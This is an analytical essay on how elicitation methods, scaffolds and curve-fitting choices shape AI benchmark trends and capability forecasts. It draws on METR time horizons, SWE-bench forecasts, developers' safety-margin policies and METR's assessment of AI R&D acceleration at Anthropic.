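As models improve, their scores on harder tasks can start to climb quickly even without any change specific to hard tasks. Success rates change slowly when they are near 0% or 100% and fastest in between, so scores speed up as harder tasks move into the middle range. In METR's data, success rates on tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 points a year afterwards. A Rasch model in which a single ability rises over time predicts 39 points a year for the later period, so the speed-up may not reflect a change specific to hard tasks.

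The exception was tasks longer than four hours, where success rose by 21 points a year instead of the predicted 13. Better scaffolds could explain the difference.

The researchers therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 problems from programming contests. The model reads a problem and writes a program without using tools or running its code. They collected results for 66 models with known release dates, 14 of which were released before September 2024. Each problem came with a label of easy, medium or hard that people had assigned before any model attempted it.

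Meng and colleagues first estimated each model's ability from the 705 easy and medium problems. They then held those estimates fixed and compared older and newer models on the 350 hard problems. If progress had been uniform, an older and a newer model of equal ability would do equally well on the hard problems too.

The newer models' log-odds of success were about 0.40 higher. At the average success rate on hard problems, this is a rise from roughly 18% to 25%. The models had no scaffold, so a better scaffold can't be the cause.

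The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the models, the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.60. When they resampled whole families of models from the same developer, the interval included zero. OpenAI's models account for much of the result, and excluding them lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15. Both figures precede a small correction for bias, which reduces the main estimate from 0.45 to 0.40.

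The result also depends on how sharply hard problems separate strong models from weak ones. Meng and colleagues assumed that hard problems do this as sharply as easier ones. The effect would disappear if hard problems did it about a fifth more sharply, but the researchers estimated that hard problems do it less sharply.

Removing the scaffold doesn't remove every difference in elicitation. Many of the newer models reason at length before they answer, so they use more tokens. Meng and colleagues count this reasoning as part of the model. They did check whether older models trailed only because they needed more tries, but those models still trailed on hard problems when allowed all ten attempts.

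This design shows that some of the extra progress on hard problems came from the models, but it doesn't show how much of METR's trend came from scaffolds. Contest problems are short and fully specified, and many agent tasks can't be done without tools. The result also suggests a problem for additive formulas that give each model a single ability. If newer models have an extra advantage on hard tasks, and they mostly run in newer scaffolds, the estimated scaffold effects may include some of that advantage.

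### Predicting how much a prompt will help

The additive formula assumes that a new method helps every model equally. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, can allow the gain to grow with a model's ability. As Ho and colleagues summarise the approach, a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in models' benchmark scores. Within a family of models, these abilities rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Researchers can estimate the abilities from published scores, without training a new series of models.

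Ruan and colleagues also used this approach to predict how much prompting techniques such as chain of thought would help stronger models. They measured weaker models with and without the technique, and fit a separate curve of score against ability for each condition. Extending both curves to a stronger model gives its predicted scores with and without the technique, and the difference between them is the predicted gain.

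For example, let S be ability on an invented scale. Suppose the log-odds of success are −2 + 0.5 × S with an ordinary prompt and −2.5 + S with the technique:

| Ability S | Ordinary prompt | With the technique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | none |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 11 points |
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 32 points |

A forecaster who had tested only models with abilities of 1 and 2 could predict the large gain at 4. The additive formula would predict a much smaller gain because it applies a single average to every model.

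The same reasoning could help with retired models. A forecaster could estimate GPT-4's ability from its published scores, then test open-weight models of similar and lower ability in old and new scaffolds. Curves fitted to the results would predict how much GPT-4 would gain from the new scaffold without anyone having to run it there. The estimate would be most reliable if some of the open models were stronger than GPT-4 and some weaker, because the forecaster wouldn't have to extrapolate.

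Matching models by ability doesn't remove differences in their training. If an open model from 2026 has the same general ability as GPT-4 but was trained extensively on tool use, it will probably gain more from an agent scaffold than GPT-4 would, so a prediction for GPT-4 based on it will be too high.

### Curve fitting can also favor new models

Statistical choices can change the scores of old and new models by different amounts even when the tests stay the same. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty against steep curves that made every model's success rate appear to fall slightly more gradually with task length than it really did. According to METR, this tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

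Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. The 80% horizons, however, changed more for older models than for recent ones.

Horizon estimates for recent models are sensitive to the choice of curve because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge these models, and none longer than 30 hours. With little data around and beyond the 50% point, the position of that point depends on results for much shorter tasks. METR showed this by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow partly because it had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve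 became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. One of them, which gives all models the same slope, best predicted results on groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fit. The shared slope is also what makes an additive scaffold term multiply every horizon by the same factor.

Errors in the human completion times also seem to matter more for the newest models. When METR tried to correct for them, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little. METR considers this correction very uncertain. Most of the alternatives it tried gave horizons within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

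A fall of 36% is about 0.6 of a doubling. In METR's bridge run, switching to new software seemed to raise newer models relative to older ones by about half a doubling for each year between them. A change in elicitation of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a different curve or a few wrong task times, unless the analyst used the same curve and task times for both methods.

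## How should a forecast allow for elicitation?

Forecasters have to predict both how good future models will be and how people will test them. A forecast that treats these two questions separately can still get both wrong.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school maths competitions. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%. At the end of that month, Google reported that its maths model Minerva had scored 50.3%.

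Google made Minerva by training its general model PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Its results show roughly where the rise came from:

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, one answer per problem | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of many answers | 50.3% |

The extra training added about 25 points and the voting about 17. Both models wrote out their working, so these figures don't show how much the reasoning steps contributed. PaLM's 8.8% suggests that the steps helped little in a model without the maths training, though they may have helped a lot once Minerva had learned to write good solutions.

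Even if the forecasters had known that models would write out their working, and had correctly ruled out voting, their 12.7% would still have been far below Minerva's 33.6%. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating what training could do, and voting made it larger.

### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

Later forecasters made their assumptions about elicitation explicit. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted agents' scores about a year ahead, once for a simple scaffold and once for the best public ones. Their method has two steps:

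R = a + b × t

score = σ(k × R + m)

Here t is a model's release date and R is its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The first equation predicts the rating of the leading models at each date. The second converts a rating into a benchmark score, using the same S-shaped function σ as METR's time-horizon curve. Together they imply that the log-odds of success rise linearly over time.

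Elicitation affects the forecast through k and m, because a model with the same general ability scores higher with a better scaffold. For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Each attempt could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

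A model's score can differ greatly between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

Pimpale and colleagues first compared six forecasting methods on older data, fitting each to early models and using it to predict later models' scores on six question-and-answer benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points for the method they chose, and 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates. A method that used a summary of other benchmark scores instead of the Chatbot Arena rating did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but those scores weren't available for every leading model. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

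These were the forecasts for agents:

| Benchmark | Elicitation | January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | low | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | high | 66% | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of elicitation changed the forecast date for reaching 90% by 22 months. The difference was smaller on Cybench, probably because fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for it.

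The dates were also very uncertain. For SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the researchers expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because no suitable data were public.

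The high-elicitation forecast is close to an as-released trend because its scaffolds changed from model to model. If the newer models also had better scaffolds, the slope includes past improvement in elicitation, and extending the trend assumes that this improvement will continue.

### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in the SWE-bench maintainers' minimal scaffold, 23 percentage points above the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026. A straight line in log-odds between the two low-elicitation predictions reaches 76.8% around January 2027, more than a year after Opus 4.5's release.

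The best reported scores were somewhat below the high-elicitation forecast of 87% for January 2026. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

Both results fall between the two forecasts, but the gap between simple and elaborate testing has shrunk. It was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts implied 33 points by January 2026. The Opus scores differ by only 4 points, even though the higher one belongs to a newer model. The gap shrank partly because scores near 100% leave less room for one, but it also shrank in log-odds, from about 1.2 to 0.24.

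One likely reason is that developers had trained newer models to do things that scaffolds used to handle, such as planning and checking a repair. Opus 4.5 can also reason at length before it acts. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out this use of extra computing power.

The comparison with the low forecast isn't exact, because the two simple scaffolds differed. The maintainers built theirs for this benchmark, and the 50-message cap in the earlier one may have stopped some long attempts. These differences could account for some of the 23 points, but we can't tell how many without running Opus 4.5 in the original scaffold.

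Faults in the benchmark make the high forecast even harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct repair, an otherwise perfect model would score about 84%, so a model may have been unable to reach the forecast 87% legitimately. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have raised their scores. The six-point miss is therefore weak evidence that models or scaffolds improved more slowly than expected.

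### Extend the trend or split it

A forecaster can extend the as-released trend, forecast models and elicitation separately, or give a range that covers several possibilities. In the invented example used earlier, the measured horizon rose from 4 to 256 minutes in three years. Five of the six doublings came from the model and one from better test methods. For the next three years, the forecast is

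horizon = 256 minutes × 2^(a + e)

where a is the number of doublings from better models and e is the number from better elicitation. A few assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption for the next three years | a + e | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Models and elicitation both improve as before | 5 + 1 | 273 hours |
| Models improve as before, elicitation gains stop | 5 + 0 | 137 hours |
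| Models improve as before, elicitation gains double | 5 + 2 | 546 hours |
| Model progress was really four doublings, elicitation gains stop | 4 + 0 | 68 hours |

The last row uses the best-method trend, in which fine-tuning and a simpler command format raised the old model's horizon to 16 minutes.

Extending the as-released trend is the simplest choice. It only requires the combined rate of progress from models and elicitation to stay the same, so faster progress in models could offset slower gains from elicitation. It also suits a forecaster who wants to predict published scores, which will include whatever methods testers are using by then.

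It makes sense to forecast gains from elicitation separately from gains from better models when there is a reason to expect one of them to change. For example, if testers already get everything they can from a model on some kind of task, a better scaffold can't raise its score further. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds had nearly closed by early 2026, so a forecast of large new gains from scaffolds there would have needed a good argument.

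New kinds of model can still open new gaps between scores obtained with different elicitation. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points on its launch day, because one harness preserved its hidden reasoning and the other didn't. In AISI's tests, the newest models also gained the most from large token budgets. If elicitation gains have stopped on one benchmark, a forecaster shouldn't assume that they will stop everywhere.

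The accuracy of a forecast that separates elicitation gains from model improvements depends on the evidence for the split, which can't be obtained from the published trend. Errors in the split cancel out if both rates continue, but not if the forecaster assumes that elicitation gains will stop. Bridge runs on old and new models are therefore most useful to forecasters who expect either rate to change.

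A range can express this uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster expects five doublings from models, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and half a doubling from elicitation, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are independent and roughly normal, the median forecast is 193 hours and the 80% range is about 84 to 446 hours. If the forecaster were certain about the gain from elicitation, the 80% range would be 95 to 393 hours, so most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the models.

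Forecasters can remove some of the uncertainty by defining the question more carefully. "What score will the best model reach?" leaves open whether voting counts, how many tokens a model may use and who chooses the scaffold. Someone forecasting MATH in 2021 could have made one forecast of the best score with one answer per problem and another of the best score by any method. Comparing both with the results would have shown whether the forecaster had misjudged the single-answer score, the gain from other methods, or both.

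### Safety margins after release

Safety assessments have a related problem, because people may find better ways to use a model after testing ends. Testers can allow for this with a safety margin, which is the extra capability they assume the model might gain later. The model passes only if its measured capability plus the margin is still below the danger level.

A margin based on an older model can be too small for a newer one. In the invented example, suppose a safety policy sets the danger level at a horizon of 12 hours. The 2026 model's horizon is 256 minutes. Switching from 2023 to 2026 methods doubled the older model's horizon, and a margin based on that doubling would put the 2026 model at 8.5 hours, below the danger level. But the same switch quadrupled the 2026 model's horizon. If future methods help it that much again, it will reach 17 hours.

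The margin also depends on who might improve the model. Ordinary users can change only the prompt and scaffold, but the developer, or someone who steals the weights, can also train it further. In METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training helped far more than better scaffolds did. If a model's weights can be downloaded, the margin has to cover improvements made at any time in the future, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

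Developers have written similar allowances into their safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, with a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase. A fourfold increase would leave only a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including better elicitation. Published estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought range from about 1.5 to 9, so that technique alone could have used up the rest of the buffer.

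The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also required a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much those improvements added. In its 2024 policy, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Regular re-testing reduces the margin a developer needs, since the margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test.

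Adding the same margin to a forecast based on the as-released trend could count some gains twice, because the trend already includes the better methods that testers will use on future models at release. A margin for a future model should cover only what people discover after that model comes out.

### Published studies often start from old models

Forecasters who base their starting point on academic papers may set it too low. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the OpenAlex database for papers about language models published from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 18,574 that tested such models. For 12,668 of these, they could measure the distance from the frontier by comparing the models tested with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index.

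The median gap was 10.45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart and differ by 7.9 points, so the median paper was about a year behind at that pace. The gap also widened by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than the large sample suggests. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date, so the researchers had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months. Those papers may be unusual, since researchers who report dates may be more likely to choose newer models. The estimated dates may also have inflated the overall gap.

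Older results are harder to correct when papers omit details about how the models were run. Only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. In the rest, a forecaster can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or reasoning being switched off. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several handicaps might combine. They multiply estimates of how much performance remains under each one, such as an older model, no reasoning or a weaker scaffold, and get about 12% of what a frontier system can do. This is only an illustration, because some of the estimates mix changes of method with changes of model. The scaffold estimate, for example, also reflects a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As they acknowledge, multiplying the estimates also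 assumes that the handicaps are independent, when in practice strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

The study gives forecasters a reason to check which model and settings produced a score before using it to measure AI at the time of publication. It doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, since nobody re-ran their tests on frontier models.

### Did progress at Anthropic double?

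METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how much can depend on the older scores. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks investigating whether AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and Anthropic gave them access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have been surprising.

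The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, is also based on item response theory. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break point and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

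The index doesn't require re-testing old models, so the old and new models may not have had equally good elicitation. METR's summary doesn't say whether Anthropic re-ran its 2024 models with 2026 scaffolds and token budgets. If it didn't, the 1.9 compares two as-released slopes and may include a change in how fast elicitation improved.

We can estimate how much an error would matter. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. Suppose straight lines connect the scores at the start of the baseline, at the break and a year later. The table shows what happens if the tests at one of these dates understated the models by two points:

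| Understated by two points | Corrected earlier rate | Corrected later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 a year | 29 a year | 1.9 |
| Models of March 2024 | 14.0 a year | 29 a year | 2.1 |
| Models of October 2025 | 16.5 a year | 27 a year | 1.6 |
| All models | 15.3 a year | 29 a year | 1.9 |

Poor elicitation near the break would have exaggerated the acceleration, because the earlier line would end too low and the later line would start too low, though poor elicitation of the oldest models would have hidden some of it. For the acceleration to disappear, the October 2025 scores would have to be about 8.4 points too low. That seems like a large error, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 differ by 7.9 points on Epoch AI's index, although the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Elicitation could plausibly account for part of the measured acceleration, but is unlikely to account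 for all of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices of analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation makes it especially important to know how Anthropic tested its older models.

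Outsiders can't settle this from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Forecasters therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with published test results.

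### Other explanations for the speed-up

The shape of the trend depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a different account, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Adding such models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

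The unreleased models make a single jump a less convincing explanation, but they don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. When dprkay re-plotted METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also seemed to fit well. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a jump raises the starting point once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains.

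*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, about a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If training for reasoning caused both speed-ups, AI assistance with research is not needed to explain Anthropic's.

Data on the whole industry support part of this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and also attributes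 this acceleration to reasoning models. These results show that reasoning training can produce a speed-up of about this size, but they don't show that it caused the speed-up at Anthropic.

METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI assistance had become the main cause by October 2026, accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it is very uncertain about that figure. According to the news site Infobae, METR also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the wider improvement, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration, even if every model had been tested in the same way.

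In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam also argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in inputs such as spending. The analysis doesn't establish how much AI itself contributed.

Naam also objects more broadly that benchmark trends are too limited a guide to real work. On research tasks inside AI companies, he puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark indexes are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed, since an expert who knows the work may finish up to ten times faster than the people who set METR's task times. The rest of the gap is a reason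 not to treat a forecast of benchmark horizons as a forecast of what AI systems will do at work.

Later in November, METR published an assessment of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

A forecaster can still use the Anthropic result as one input to a range. If time horizons would otherwise double every 131 days, and they accelerate in the same proportion as the index, they would grow about 15-fold in a year at 1.4 times the earlier rate and 40-fold at 1.9 times, compared with 7-fold without acceleration. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the 131-day trend already includes some of the recent models and an index based on Anthropic's internal tests may not track performance on METR's tasks.
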